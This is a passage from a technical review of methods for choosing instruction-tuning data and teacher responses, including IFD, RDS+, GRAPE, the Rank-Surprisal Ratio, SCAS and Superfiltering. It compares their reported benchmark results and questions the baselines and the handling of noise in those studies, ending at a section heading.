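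One method has since beaten random selection on an even larger scale. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, selected 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million and trained Llama-2-7B on them. Their best method, RDS+, represents each example by an average of the student's internal activations and picks the examples most similar to a few samples from the target tasks. It averaged 50.9 over seven benchmarks, compared with 49.5 for a mixture assembled by hand and 47.5 for a random selection balanced across sources. Only one other automatic method beat balanced random selection, with 48.0.

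Unlike random selection, IFD and r-IFD, RDS+ gets examples of the kind of task that will appear in the test. How much this helps depends on the examples. With queries from Arena-Hard in place of samples from the test tasks, RDS+ still scored 50.4, but with conversations from WildChat it scored 47.8, about the same as random. In a second experiment, with Llama-3.1-8B and a different pool, RDS+ scored 76.1 with samples from the test tasks and 67.3 with Arena-Hard, while balanced random selection scored 74.7. RDS+ can therefore work well when a developer knows what the model is for.

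IFD had the lowest average in the 326,000-example test, at 35.7, but it beat balanced random selection on AlpacaEval, 57.4 to 43.2. On SQuAD, which asks for short answers taken from a passage, IFD scored 17.0 and random selection scored 87.9. Ivison and colleagues suggest that IFD tends to select from particular sources of data, and that AlpacaEval scores rise with training on text from GPT models. Han and Huang found a similar but milder pattern, in which IFD beat DEITA on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost to it on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems.

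This matters for Selective Reflection-Tuning because nearly all the evidence that selection helps comes from AlpacaEval and GPT-4's judgments, where a method based on IFD is likely to look best. Li and colleagues' models held steady on multiple-choice benchmarks, which rules out a collapse like the one on SQuAD across all tasks, but none of those benchmarks requires a short written answer.

More recent methods show modest gains over random selection. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) selects 10,000 examples and reports average scores 1% to 3% above the best of several baselines, including random selection and IFD. In Xia and colleagues' results, the best and worst of five random draws differed by 2% to 5%, so confirming a gain of this size requires repeated runs. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) measures how well the trained model predicts held-out text, and finds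 that selection is only slightly better than random choice when the training pool and the target text come from the same source. Selection would probably add little for rewritten instruction data, since a single teacher wrote all of it from the same prompts.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also tested selection. They rated Greek reasoning examples for signs of real problem solving, such as backtracking and checking, and trained a model on the 15,607 with the highest ratings. It scored 69.5, compared with 69.0 for a model trained on 15,607 random examples and 69.5 for one trained on all 62,562. They had predicted that the model trained on selected examples would lead by more than 2 points.

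They present this as proof that data selection does nothing, but their own measurements of noise make it much weaker evidence. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 6.2, so selection could have helped or hurt by 5 points and still produced a gap of 0.5. The score also came from a formula they wrote by hand, not from the student's probabilities, so it bears only indirectly on student selection.

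### Choosing examples and choosing responses

All of these larger tests concern which examples to keep. Each instruction comes with one response, and the method decides whether the pair goes into the training set. A student could instead choose among several responses to the same instruction and keep every instruction. If $S$ is a subset of the $N$ instructions and $k(i)$ is the response chosen for instruction $i$, the two resulting training sets are

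$$D_{\text{examples}} = \{(x_i, y_i) : i \in S\}, \qquad D_{\text{responses}} = \{(x_i, y_i^{k(i)}) : i = 1, \dots, N\}$$

Choosing examples changes the size of the training set and its mix of topics. If a score favors short, open-ended instructions, the training set may contain too little mathematics or too few questions with brief answers. This could be what happened to IFD in the larger tests. Choosing among responses keeps every instruction, so it can't remove a topic. It can still harm training by favoring responses that are wrong or badly written, but Xia and colleagues' explanation for the failure of selection mostly doesn't apply to choosing responses.

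The two also need different baselines. Choosing examples should be compared with taking a random subset of the same size, and choosing responses with taking a random response to each instruction. When the candidates are an original response and a teacher's revision of it, comparing against always taking the revision is even more important, because that rule requires no computation and already works well.

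The last step of Selective Reflection-Tuning only chooses which examples to keep. It compares two responses to one instruction, and when the original response wins, it drops the whole example. The poor record of IFD and similar scores against random subsets is therefore directly relevant to this step. The earlier choice between an old and a new instruction is different, because it replaces one task with another and leaves the number of examples unchanged.

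If the random version did keep old responses, it was a baseline for choosing responses, but Li and colleagues compared it with a method that chooses examples. They could have tested the choice of responses with their existing data by restoring the original whenever it had the better r-IFD score, instead of discarding the pair. The student would then have trained on all 70,000 instructions, and a comparison with unfiltered revision would have shown whether the responses the student selected were better to learn from.

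## Which student score predicts useful data

Several newer methods keep every instruction and use the student only to choose among responses, but they differ in which responses they favor. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, proposed GRAPE, which picks the response to which the student assigns the highest probability. The Rank-Surprisal Ratio, which Yang and colleagues introduced in January 2026, favors responses that are somewhat improbable but whose tokens are still among the student's more likely choices. Student-Centric Answer Sampling (SCAS), which Hu and colleagues released in May 2026, favors responses that would change the student's weights least.

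All three compute their scores from the student's predictions as it processes the response. SelectIT (2024) instead prompts the model to rate each example from 1 to 5. It calculates the rating from the probabilities of the five digits, which even a base model can provide.

### One question with three answers

Suppose a question has three correct answers. For each answer, the table gives the average surprisal, or loss, of its tokens and their average rank. A token's rank is its place in the student's list of possible next tokens, with the most probable token at 1.

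| Answer | Average surprisal | Average rank | Rank divided by surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| B | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| C | 1.6 | 6.4 | 4.0 |

GRAPE picks A, which has the lowest surprisal, and the Rank-Surprisal Ratio picks B. A rule that favors difficulty picks C, following the long-standing machine learning practice of training on the examples that are hardest for the model. SCAS also uses the student's internal activations, so the table isn't enough to determine its choice, but it would probably pick A. One part of its score grows with the square of surprisal, so that part is 3.2 times as large for B as for A if the activations are alike.

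The disagreement comes from how training works. If the student gives the correct next token a probability of $p$, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to $1-p$. The push is 0.05 for a token with probability 0.95 and 0.8 for one with probability 0.2. Answer A is therefore easy to learn, but it mostly repeats what the student would have written anyway. The student could learn the most from answer C, but it may learn to imitate the wording without the reasoning behind it.

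### Choosing the most probable response

For an instruction $x_i$ with a set of candidate responses $R_i$, GRAPE selects

$$y_i^* = \underset{y \in R_i}{\arg\max}\; p_\theta(y \mid x_i)$$

where $\theta$ is the student before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues argue that a base model learned what it knows from far more text than fine-tuning provides, and that training on unfamiliar responses can distort or erase that knowledge.

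As written, GRAPE's formula uses the probability of the whole response, which falls with every extra token. A 100-token response with an average surprisal of 0.6 per token would score higher than a 200-token response with an average of 0.4, because its total surprisal is 60 instead of 80. Using the average would reverse the ranking. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) and *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) both describe GRAPE as using the average, so later tests may have tested a slightly different rule.

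In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues used about 80,800 questions in coding, mathematics and logic. They added roughly ten responses per question from six models and kept the ones with valid answers. The table shows averages over nine scores from six coding and mathematics benchmarks. All the training sets had the same number of responses, except in the runs with three times the data.

| Student | Original responses | Llama-3.1-405B only | Three times the data | GRAPE |
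|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

GRAPE was best for every student, and using three times as many randomly chosen responses never beat the original data. For Llama-3.1-8B, more than 40% of the drop with the larger random dataset came from MATH problems that required writing a program, where its score fell from 31.0 to 11.2. The random data may have hurt that answer format more than it hurt reasoning in general.

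The reported gap between GRAPE and the original data is probably larger than the real one for Qwen. Two of Qwen's nine reported scores on the original data are identical to Llama-3.2-3B's and well below Qwen's scores with any other dataset, so they look like a copying error.

This experiment has no baseline using one random draw of the same size from the new pool, but the next one does. Zhang and colleagues took 350,400 instructions that already had at least two different responses from the public training data of the Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 model families. Compared with choosing a response at random, choosing the most probable one raised the average score from 32.8 to 35.9 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 28.1 to 31.9 for Mistral-7B and from 46.1 to 48.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. Two of the six scores in these averages come from AlpacaEval. Without them, the gains are 3.2, 3.9 and 1.3 points.

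Choosing the least probable response appears to do worse than choosing at random, with averages of 30.8, 25.5 and 42.6. The paper's table labels this row "Highest", but its list of baselines describes only a lowest-probability version.

Familiarity may explain only part of the gains. Some responses in the pool came from ordinary fine-tuning data, and others had won a comparison against another response. Training on only the fine-tuning responses gave 30.5, 24.9 and 43.4, all below the scores from random choice. If the students tended to assign higher probability to the winning responses, GRAPE would have selected better responses as well as more familiar ones.

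A smaller test avoids this problem because all the candidates come from one teacher. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten responses per instruction from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and trained Mistral-7B on the most probable one. The student's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 28.1%, compared with 25.8% when it was trained on an existing dataset of the same teacher's responses. The ordinary win rate rose much more, from 24.3% to 33.1%, which suggests that the selected data also made the student's answers longer.

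Familiarity isn't all that matters, because two students scored lower when trained on their own writing than on the original responses. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each base model, had it write solutions, and trained a fresh copy on those. Mistral-7B scored 28.4, compared with 32.7 after training on the original responses, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 29.4 instead of 36.8. They attribute the lower scores to a loss of variety in the solutions. GRAPE therefore seems to need candidates that other, stronger models wrote.

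### Dividing rank by surprisal

Yang and colleagues found that low surprisal was a poor predictor of useful reasoning data. They compared mathematics solutions from 11 teachers. Magistral-Small and Nemotron-Super wrote the text that was most predictable to the student, Qwen-2.5-7B, but the student did better with several other teachers. The two GPT-OSS models wrote the least predictable text, and the student did much worse with them. The best teachers for this student wrote text of intermediate predictability.

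The Rank-Surprisal Ratio of a token is its rank in the student's predictions divided by its surprisal. A token ranked first with a probability of 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.105 and a ratio of 9.5. A token ranked second with a probability of 0.2 has a ratio of 1.2. A token ranked 500th with a probability of 0.0001 has a ratio of 10.9, because the method caps ranks at 100. A low ratio therefore indicates a token that is not the student's top prediction but is still a reasonable alternative.

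A plain average of these ratios is unstable, because a token the student is almost certain of can have an enormous ratio. Weighting each token by its surprisal avoids this, and the surprisals cancel in the numerator. With $r_t$ for the rank, capped at 100, and $s_t$ for the surprisal,

$$\text{RSR}(y) = \frac{\sum_t s_t \,(r_t / s_t)}{\sum_t s_t} = \frac{\sum_t r_t}{\sum_t s_t}$$

To see which kinds of text have a low ratio, Yang and colleagues simulated a student with a vocabulary of 50 tokens. Its predictions mixed a dominant pattern, which supplied 80% of its text, with a minor one that supplied the rest. The researchers then sampled 10,000 tokens from each of four sources.

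| Source of the text | Average probability | Average surprisal | Average rank | Average token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant pattern | 0.41 | 1.38 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
| Minor pattern | 0.10 | 2.73 | 4.31 | 1.30 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.35 | 1.67 | 2.93 | 1.62 |
| A different pattern | 0.08 | 4.73 | 11.57 | 2.23 |

The minor pattern has the lowest ratio even though its surprisal is twice that of the dominant pattern. So the ratio can separate text that is unusual for the student from text that is foreign to it. The simulation can't show that unusual text is better for training, because Yang and colleagues assumed this from the start and didn't train any models in the simulation.

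The evidence from real students is much stronger. For each of five students, Yang and colleagues ranked the 11 teachers twice, once by the ratio of their solutions and once by the student's accuracy after training. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.86, compared with 0.49 for surprisal and 0.59 for rank alone. A crude score that doesn't use the student reached 0.65. It combines the length of a solution with how often it contains words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore".

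The average correlation depends on the cap on ranks. It is 0.86 with a cap of 100, 0.82 with a cap of 500, and 0.70 with a cap of 50 or no cap. If Yang and colleagues chose 100 by looking at these correlations, 0.86 is somewhat too high.

Most of surprisal's correlation with accuracy comes from the GPT-OSS models and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, which were generally the weakest teachers and wrote the least predictable solutions. Across the other eight teachers, the published figures give an average correlation with accuracy of about −0.1 for low surprisal and about 0.7 for the ratio. Surprisal can therefore identify very unsuitable text, but it is little help in choosing the best of the more ordinary solutions.

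Yang and colleagues also used the scores to choose individual solutions. Each of their 5,000 problems had 33 candidates, three from each teacher, and each rule picked one. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Rule | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-14B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.9 | 53.9 | 45.7 | 22.1 | 70.2 | 44.0 |
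| Lowest surprisal | 28.9 | 53.3 | 46.4 | 23.5 | 73.4 | 45.1 |
| Smallest gradient | 30.9 | 59.1 | 49.5 | 26.1 | 72.7 | 47.7 |
| Highest rating from a model judge | 32.8 | 59.1 | 51.8 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 48.5 |
| Lowest Rank-Surprisal Ratio | 34.8 | 61.4 | 53.2 | 28.5 | 78.6 | 51.3 |

Each figure is an average of three training runs. The ratio is best for every student and beats random choice by 7.3 points on average, a far larger gain than lowest surprisal gives.

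Much of this gain comes from finding a good teacher. QwQ-32B, among the best teachers for most of these students, wrote 45% to 77% of the solutions the ratio selected. In a test with seven teachers that left QwQ-32B out, the ratio still beat random choice, by 76.8 to 72.8 for Qwen-3-14B and by 50.0 to 47.3 for Qwen-2.5-7B. But the best single teacher among the seven gave higher scores, 77.2 and 52.0. The ratio is useful when a developer doesn't know which teacher to use, but it may add little once the developer has found a good one.

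Averaging surprisal over a long solution can also hide an important step. A 30-token step with an average surprisal of 4 per token adds only 0.013 to the average for a 9,000-token solution, even if the whole argument depends on it. *The Signal is in the Steps* proposes scoring long solutions locally. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, though, predicting each token from just the few sentences before it raised surprisal's correlation only from 0.49 to 0.51.

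*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) finds the point where the student's own reasoning went wrong, then chooses among corrections by the average log-probability the student assigns to the eight sentences that follow. This still favors familiar text, but it measures familiarity only at the step the student failed to make.

### Larger students and longer training

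GRAPE succeeded by selecting the most probable responses, which seems to conflict with the weak results for low surprisal in Yang and colleagues' test. Training length may explain part of the conflict. Zhang and colleagues trained their students for one pass over the data, while Yang and colleagues trained theirs for eight or ten.

*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) compared GRAPE's rule with its opposite. Two teachers, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27b-it, answered 12,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, one training set included the answer to which the student assigned the highest probability, and the other included the answer with the lowest. The table shows average scores across the paper's ten benchmarks.

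| Student | Most probable, one pass | Least probable, one pass | Most probable, five passes | Least probable, five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21.8 | 13.3 | 23.4 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 29.7 | 18.7 | 32.1 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1 | 35.0 | 47.8 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.9 | 38.3 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.6 | 64.7 | 69.6 | 71.1 |

After one pass over the training data, all five students do better with familiar answers. After five passes, the two largest do slightly better with unfamiliar answers, while the two smallest still do much worse with them. Dang and colleagues saw small students trained on unfamiliar answers repeat the question or get stuck in a loop. They conclude that a model needs enough capacity and enough training to benefit from such answers.

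The evidence for the reversal in larger students is weaker than the evidence for the early advantage of familiar text. Dang and colleagues saved each model 20 times during the five passes and reported its best score on each benchmark, which favors runs whose scores fluctuate more. The final leads are only 1.0 and 1.5 points. The students differ in more than size, since the 7-billion-parameter student is specialized for mathematics. Because every student is a Qwen model, the familiar answers probably came mostly from the Qwen teacher and the unfamiliar ones from Gemma.

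Even so, Yang and colleagues' figures show a similar pattern. Across the eight teachers other than GPT-OSS and Phi-4, the correlation between low surprisal and accuracy is about 0.4 for the 3-billion-parameter student and about −0.7 for the 14-billion-parameter one. The correlations for the three students of intermediate size fall between these values. Eight teachers are too few to measure any one of these correlations well, but together the correlations suggest that familiar text is less useful for larger students.

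The kind of task may matter too. *InstructDiff* (2026) briefly trains a copy of the student on random examples, then measures how much this changes the entropy (uncertainty) of its predictions. Selecting the examples with the lowest values on this measure worked best in every domain. For reasoning tasks, those were examples on which the training had made the student less certain. A rule that favors confident predictions would not account for this.

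### Choosing the smallest update

SCAS treats a small change to the student as an advantage. Hu and colleagues start from the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that an example would make to the student's weights. For one weight matrix $W$, with $z_i$ for the activations that feed into it at token $i$ and $g_i$ for the error signal there, the squared size of the gradient is

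$$\lVert \nabla_W L \rVert^2 = \sum_{i,j} (z_i \cdot z_j)(g_i \cdot g_j)$$

They split this sum into pairs of answer tokens, pairs with one answer token and one question token, and pairs of question tokens. The last part hardly differs between answers to the same question, so they drop it. They then replace the error signals with average losses, because computing the real ones would require a backward pass through the model for every candidate. This gives the score

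$$S = (1-\lambda)\, d_A^2\, \lVert \mu_A \rVert^2 + \lambda\, d_A\, d_Q\, (\mu_A \cdot \mu_Q)$$

Here $d_A$ and $d_Q$ are the student's average losses on the answer and the question. $\mu_A$ and $\mu_Q$ are the averages of its final-layer activations over the answer and the question, after scaling each activation to length 1. The term $\lVert \mu_A \rVert^2$ is close to 1 when the activations for the answer's tokens point in nearly the same direction, and smaller when their directions vary. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two parts, and values around 0.4 to 0.6 generally worked best.

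The procedure has three rounds:

1. Score every candidate answer with the current student.
2. Sort each question's answers from the lowest score to the highest and divide them into five groups.
3. Draw one answer at random from the lowest group and train the student on it.

The updated student then scores all the answers again for the next round. A typical question in the MATH dataset has about 25 correct answers, and the lowest-scoring group contains five of them. Always choosing the single lowest-scoring answer worked less well, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise in the scores.

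Tests of the method used answers from 30 teachers to mathematics questions, with incorrect answers removed. For open-ended instructions, one teacher, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote ten responses to each instruction. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GRACE, from *In Good GRACES*, is the gradient-based score for choosing a teacher, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

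| Method | Average of six tests | Average of four mathematics tests | IFEval | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAS | 60.26 | 60.8 | 68.6 | 49.6 |
| GRACE | 56.78 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 47.5 |
| Rank-Surprisal Ratio, choosing a teacher | 46.89 | 43.5 | 60.1 | 47.4 |
| Rank-Surprisal Ratio, choosing answers | 41.88 | 35.5 | 61.0 | 48.4 |
| Perplexity | 31.49 | 19.7 | 62.3 | 47.8 |
| IFD | 31.24 | 19.4 | 61.9 | 47.9 |

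SCAS also had the highest average for the other four students with published scores, by 3.2 to 4.2 points. The comparison doesn't include choosing a correct answer at random, so it can't show how much any of these methods improves on random choice. Re-scoring may also give SCAS an advantage unrelated to its formula. Its students can see up to three different answers to each question over the three rounds, while the other methods' students saw the same answer each time if those methods chose only once.

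A small gradient does not always indicate useful data. In one experiment in *In Good GRACES*, on multiple-choice reasoning questions, Gemma-2B teachers had GRACE scores about ten times worse than those of Qwen-Math teachers, but students of the Gemma teachers reached 56.4%, compared with 41.0% for students of the Qwen-Math teachers.

### Why the results conflict

The Rank-Surprisal Ratio was the best score in Yang and colleagues' tests, but it was well behind in Hu and colleagues' tests, where GRACE was best. When Yang and colleagues used each score to choose teachers for their students, GRACE averaged 45.6 and the ratio averaged 48.3. The two groups' experiments differ in several ways.

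| | Yang and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
| Teachers for mathematics | 11 reasoning models | 30 models of many kinds |
| Maximum length of a solution | About 31,000 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Incorrect solutions | Kept | Removed |
| Passes over the data | 8 or 10 | 3 |

Removing incorrect solutions is probably not the reason. When Yang and colleagues removed them wherever a correct one was available, the average for the ratio fell only from 51.3 to 50.7.

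The length limit could matter much more. QwQ-32B's solutions, which made up much of the data selected using the ratio, average about 9,000 tokens. Most solutions that long would exceed Hu and colleagues' limit, so their pool lacked the kind of text that had made the ratio successful.

The ratio also behaves differently when the student is already confident, because surprisal can fall almost to zero but rank cannot fall below 1. Suppose a well-trained student gives one correct answer an average surprisal of 0.2 and an average rank of 1.2, and another a surprisal of 0.4 and a rank of 1.7. Their ratios are 6.0 and 4.3, so the rule picks the less familiar answer. When surprisal is this low, minimising the ratio comes close to maximising surprisal. An instruction-tuned model solving school mathematics is likely to be this confident far more often than a base model working through long solutions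 to competition problems.

Hu and colleagues' measurements support this explanation. For each question, they compared each method's ranking of the answers with a ranking by the true size of the gradient. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, the average correlation was 0.84 for SCAS, which prefers small gradients, and −0.63 for the ratio when it was used to choose answers. So the ratio tended to prefer the answers that would change the student most.

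The same measurements probably explain why the perplexity baseline scored so low. Its correlation was −0.84, nearly the opposite of SCAS, which is what a rule that picks the highest perplexity should produce. Hu and colleagues say they tried both directions for perplexity and IFD, but they print only one row for each and don't say which direction it represents. If the perplexity row comes from picking high perplexity, it tests the opposite of GRAPE.

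They did test something very close to GRAPE's rule in another experiment, under a different name. One simplified version of SCAS removes the activations and keeps only the losses:

$$S_{\text{loss}} = (1-\lambda)\, d_A^2 + \lambda\, d_A\, d_Q$$

The loss on the question is the same for every answer to it, so this score rises and falls with $d_A$ alone. Ranking answers by it therefore orders them by perplexity, lowest first. Hu and colleagues report that this version did worse than full SCAS on MATH but about as well as always taking the answer with the lowest full score. Selecting for low perplexity is therefore much more competitive with SCAS than the main results suggest.

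The perplexity baseline also did much worse than an uninformative score should. On MATH, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student reached 54.6 when it trained on answers from the strongest of nine teachers, without selection, and 16.6 with the perplexity baseline. An uninformative score should do about as well as random choice among correct answers. A result this far below the strongest teacher's suggests that the rule systematically selected the answers that were worst for the student.

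IFD's results are harder to explain, because its correlation with gradient size was −0.35 for the 7-billion-parameter student and close to zero for the 3-billion-parameter one, so it didn't just pick the largest updates. In its usual direction, IFD selects answers that the question does little to predict, but a good solution to a mathematics problem should depend heavily on the problem. Among 25 correct solutions, the one with the highest IFD could easily be the most rambling or the most oddly formatted. On IFEval and LiveBench, where all the candidates came from one teacher, IFD scored about the same as most other methods.

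The students' starting points may matter more than any of the formulas. The Qwen team reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 91.6% on GSM8K and 75.5% on MATH as released. After training with SCAS, it scored 89.4% and 69.9%. Differences in testing could explain these gaps, but there is no sign that the training improved the model on these benchmarks. A student that already solves most of the problems has little to gain from a teacher's answers, so the rule that changes it least will probably look best. Yang and colleagues' base models still had to learn to reason at length, so they needed text that differed from what they would have written. Selective Reflection-Tuning also used base models as students, so the results from Yang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues are a better guide to filtering a teacher's rewrites for such students.

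## Whether the scoring model has to be the student

Li and colleagues compute every score with the student's own untrained weights, because they expect the data another model scores highly to differ from the data the student needs. If they are right, scores from a different model should pick clearly worse training data. *Superfiltering*, which appeared in the same month (February 2024) with the same first author, tested a very different model. It used GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, to select instruction data for Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

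### GPT-2 as a filter

The method needs no extra training. GPT-2 computes the IFD of every example in a dataset, and the student trains on the 5%, 10% or 15% with the highest scores below 1. The table compares GPT-2's scores with those of Llama-2-7B. The last three columns show how much the two models' selections overlap.

| Dataset | Rank correlation of IFD | Overlap, top 5% | Overlap, top 10% | Overlap, top 15% |
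|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.68 | 28% | 41% | 49% |
| Alpaca-GPT-4 | 0.79 | 24% | 40% | 51% |
| WizardLM | 0.80 | 42% | 54% | 61% |

The correlations are high, but more than half of the examples in GPT-2's top 5% are missing from the student's top 5%. Both can be true because a rank correlation measures agreement across the whole dataset, while a filter depends only on the order near its cutoff. In a list of 20 examples, moving the first to fourth place leaves the correlation with the original order at 0.99 but replaces the only example in the top 5%.

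Even so, the overlap is lower than these correlations would normally produce. If the two sets of scores followed a joint normal distribution, the top 5% would overlap by about 39% for Alpaca and 50% for the other two datasets. The models therefore agree least about the highest-scoring examples, which matter most for filtering. The upper limit of 1 may be part of the reason, because an example that scores 0.99 with Llama and 1.01 with GPT-2 is near the top of Llama's list and absent from GPT-2's.

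*Superfiltering* tested whether the disagreement matters by training Llama-2-7B on subsets of Alpaca and comparing each model with one trained on the full dataset. GPT-4 judged 218 answers from each model. A score of 1 means the two models did equally well, as in Li and colleagues' comparisons.

| Model that chose the data | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 0.936 | 0.968 | 0.977 |
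| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 1.133 | 1.101 | 1.193 |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 1.064 | 1.165 | 1.128 |
| GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) | 1.096 | 1.197 | 1.156 |
| Llama-2-7B, the student | 1.303 | 1.330 | 1.294 |

GPT-2's choices beat random ones at every size, and on average they gain about half as much over random as the student's choices do. In direct comparisons, the model trained on the student's choices finished ahead of the one trained on GPT-2's by 32, 52 and 16 comparisons out of 218. But GPT-2 scored the dataset about 20 times as fast as the student, in 8 minutes rather than 161.

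Each score in the table has a standard error of about 0.06, so the differences among the three small filters could easily be due to chance. GPT-Neo's selections overlapped with the student's more than GPT-2's did, at 38% in Alpaca's top 5%, but the data it selected was not clearly better.

Agreement between models also doesn't make a score useful. GPT-2's perplexities correlate with the student's at 0.73 to 0.76, about as well as its IFD scores do. Yet a model trained on the 5% of Alpaca selected by GPT-2's perplexities scored 0.261, far below one trained on randomly selected data.

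The benefit of GPT-2's filter nearly disappears on the better data in Alpaca-GPT-4. With the original Alpaca data, human evaluators preferred the model trained on the filtered 5% in 50 of 100 comparisons and the full-data model in 32. With Alpaca-GPT-4, the split was 49 to 46. GPT-2's filter was compared with the student's own for only one student and only on the original Alpaca data, so it is uncertain how much performance would be lost by using GPT-2 with other students or datasets.

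### Why the rankings agree

*Superfiltering* attributes the agreement to pretraining, since small and large models learn from similar text. The models also rank similar kinds of instruction highest and lowest, which supports this explanation. Among the 5% of Alpaca with the highest IFD, the pair "write story" appears 119 times in Llama's selection and 117 times in GPT-2's. Among the 5% with the lowest, "rewrite sentence" appears 140 times in Llama's selection and 124 times in GPT-2's.

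We would also expect this if IFD mostly measures how loosely an instruction constrains its response. But the counts don't show whether the two models chose the same stories. The models' scores could agree about the type of task but disagree about individual examples, which would produce both the high correlations and the low overlap.

Averaging over many examples should then make a substitute scorer more reliable, and Xu and colleagues provide a test. They used the average IFD of each teacher's answers to predict how good a teacher it would be. The rank correlation with students' actual performance averaged 0.76 when GPT-2 computed the IFD and 0.84 when the student did. Using the student's own IFD raised the correlation for all five students, by 0.06 to 0.11. The choice of scorer mattered more for perplexity, where the average correlation was 0.11 with GPT-2 and 0.43 with the student. Both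 versions of IFD did worse than the best reward model, which uses nothing from the student and had a correlation of 0.87.

### The teacher's stored likelihoods

Another substitute for the student is the model that wrote the text. During reinforcement learning, a teacher writes many answers, and the training software records the probability the teacher gave to each. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (November 2026) uses these records to select data for students. Its teachers, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, wrote 16 answers to a problem each time it came up in training. For each problem, the method keeps the correct answer with the highest average log-probability per token under the teacher.

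GRAPE makes the same choice using the student's probabilities, so every new student has to process all the correct answers. The full archive for the 4-billion-parameter mathematics teacher has 239,592 answers and 167.7 million tokens. Selecting with stored likelihoods requires no further passes.

The substitution works only if teacher and student tend to favor the same answers. Agreement on the top answer was highest for students in the teacher's Qwen3 family and lowest for Gemma-2-2B. The table shows average accuracy on MATH500 (500 competition problems) and two coding benchmarks for four students trained on one correct answer to each problem.

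| Teacher and task | Random correct answer | Highest teacher likelihood | Highest student likelihood (GRAPE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 41.8 | 44.4 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 42.0 | 42.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, coding | 36.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

Using the student's own scores adds about a point in mathematics and nothing in coding. With only one training run per student, these differences are hard to separate from noise. Gemma-2-2B gained 1.6 points from its own scores with each teacher, as its low agreement would suggest. But Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 4.1 points with one teacher and lost 0.1 with the other, and SmolLM3-3B gained 2.1 and lost 1.1.

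Some of what likelihood measures is ordinary quality. In one coding problem, random selection picked a correct program followed by thousands of tokens of unrelated Android code, while selection by the teacher's likelihood picked a clean 114-token solution. Almost any student would be better off with the clean one. But selecting by likelihood can also make run-on answers more common, because repeated text is very predictable. Of the 3,252 coding answers with the highest teacher likelihood, 34 reached the 8,192-token limit, compared with 14 of the randomly selected ones. One of the 34 repeated the word "assistant" until it reached the limit. Selecting by a student's average log-probability would probably favor such answers too.

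Stored likelihoods would be less useful for deciding whether to accept a rewrite. A teacher will usually assign a higher probability to its own revision than to an original that another model wrote, so accepting the more probable text would mean accepting nearly every rewrite. The likelihoods could still help choose among several revisions by the same teacher.

### Loss on rephrased questions

*From Weeks to Hours* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) keeps the student as the scorer but has it score much less text. The aim is to choose a teacher before generating full solutions. Each candidate teacher explains in its own words what a problem requires, and the untrained student computes its loss on the first 100 tokens. The teacher with the lowest average loss is chosen.

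The test used 1,000 mathematics problems, six teachers and one student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The student trained on full solutions from one teacher at a time. Its average score on four benchmarks was 43.6% with QwQ-32B as the teacher, 37.3% with Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, 34.4% and 24.9% with two Gemma 4 models, and under 15% with each of Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. Teachers with a higher rephrasing loss generally produced worse students.

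The rephrasing prompt is essential. When the teachers began solving the problems without rephrasing them, the student's loss on the opening tokens had a rank correlation of only −0.09 with its later accuracy across the six teachers. Jin and colleagues explain that a low loss on a rephrased question indicates familiar language, while a low loss on reasoning can also mean that the reasoning contains nothing new to the student. This distinction is sensible and may explain why low surprisal works poorly for choosing long solutions.

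The experiment used only one student, so it can't show that different students need different teachers. Its results partly match Yang and colleagues' larger comparison, in which QwQ-32B was also among the best teachers for most students and GPT-OSS-120B among the worst. But Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, which came second here, was last for all five students in that comparison. Some of the low scores may have little to do with language. The student scored 42.1% on MATH500 after training on Qwen3.6-27B's solutions, while the Qwen team reports 75.5% on MATH for the student as released. Jin and colleagues cut solutions off at 16,384 tokens, so many solutions from a teacher that reasons at length may be missing their endings.

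### The cost of scoring again

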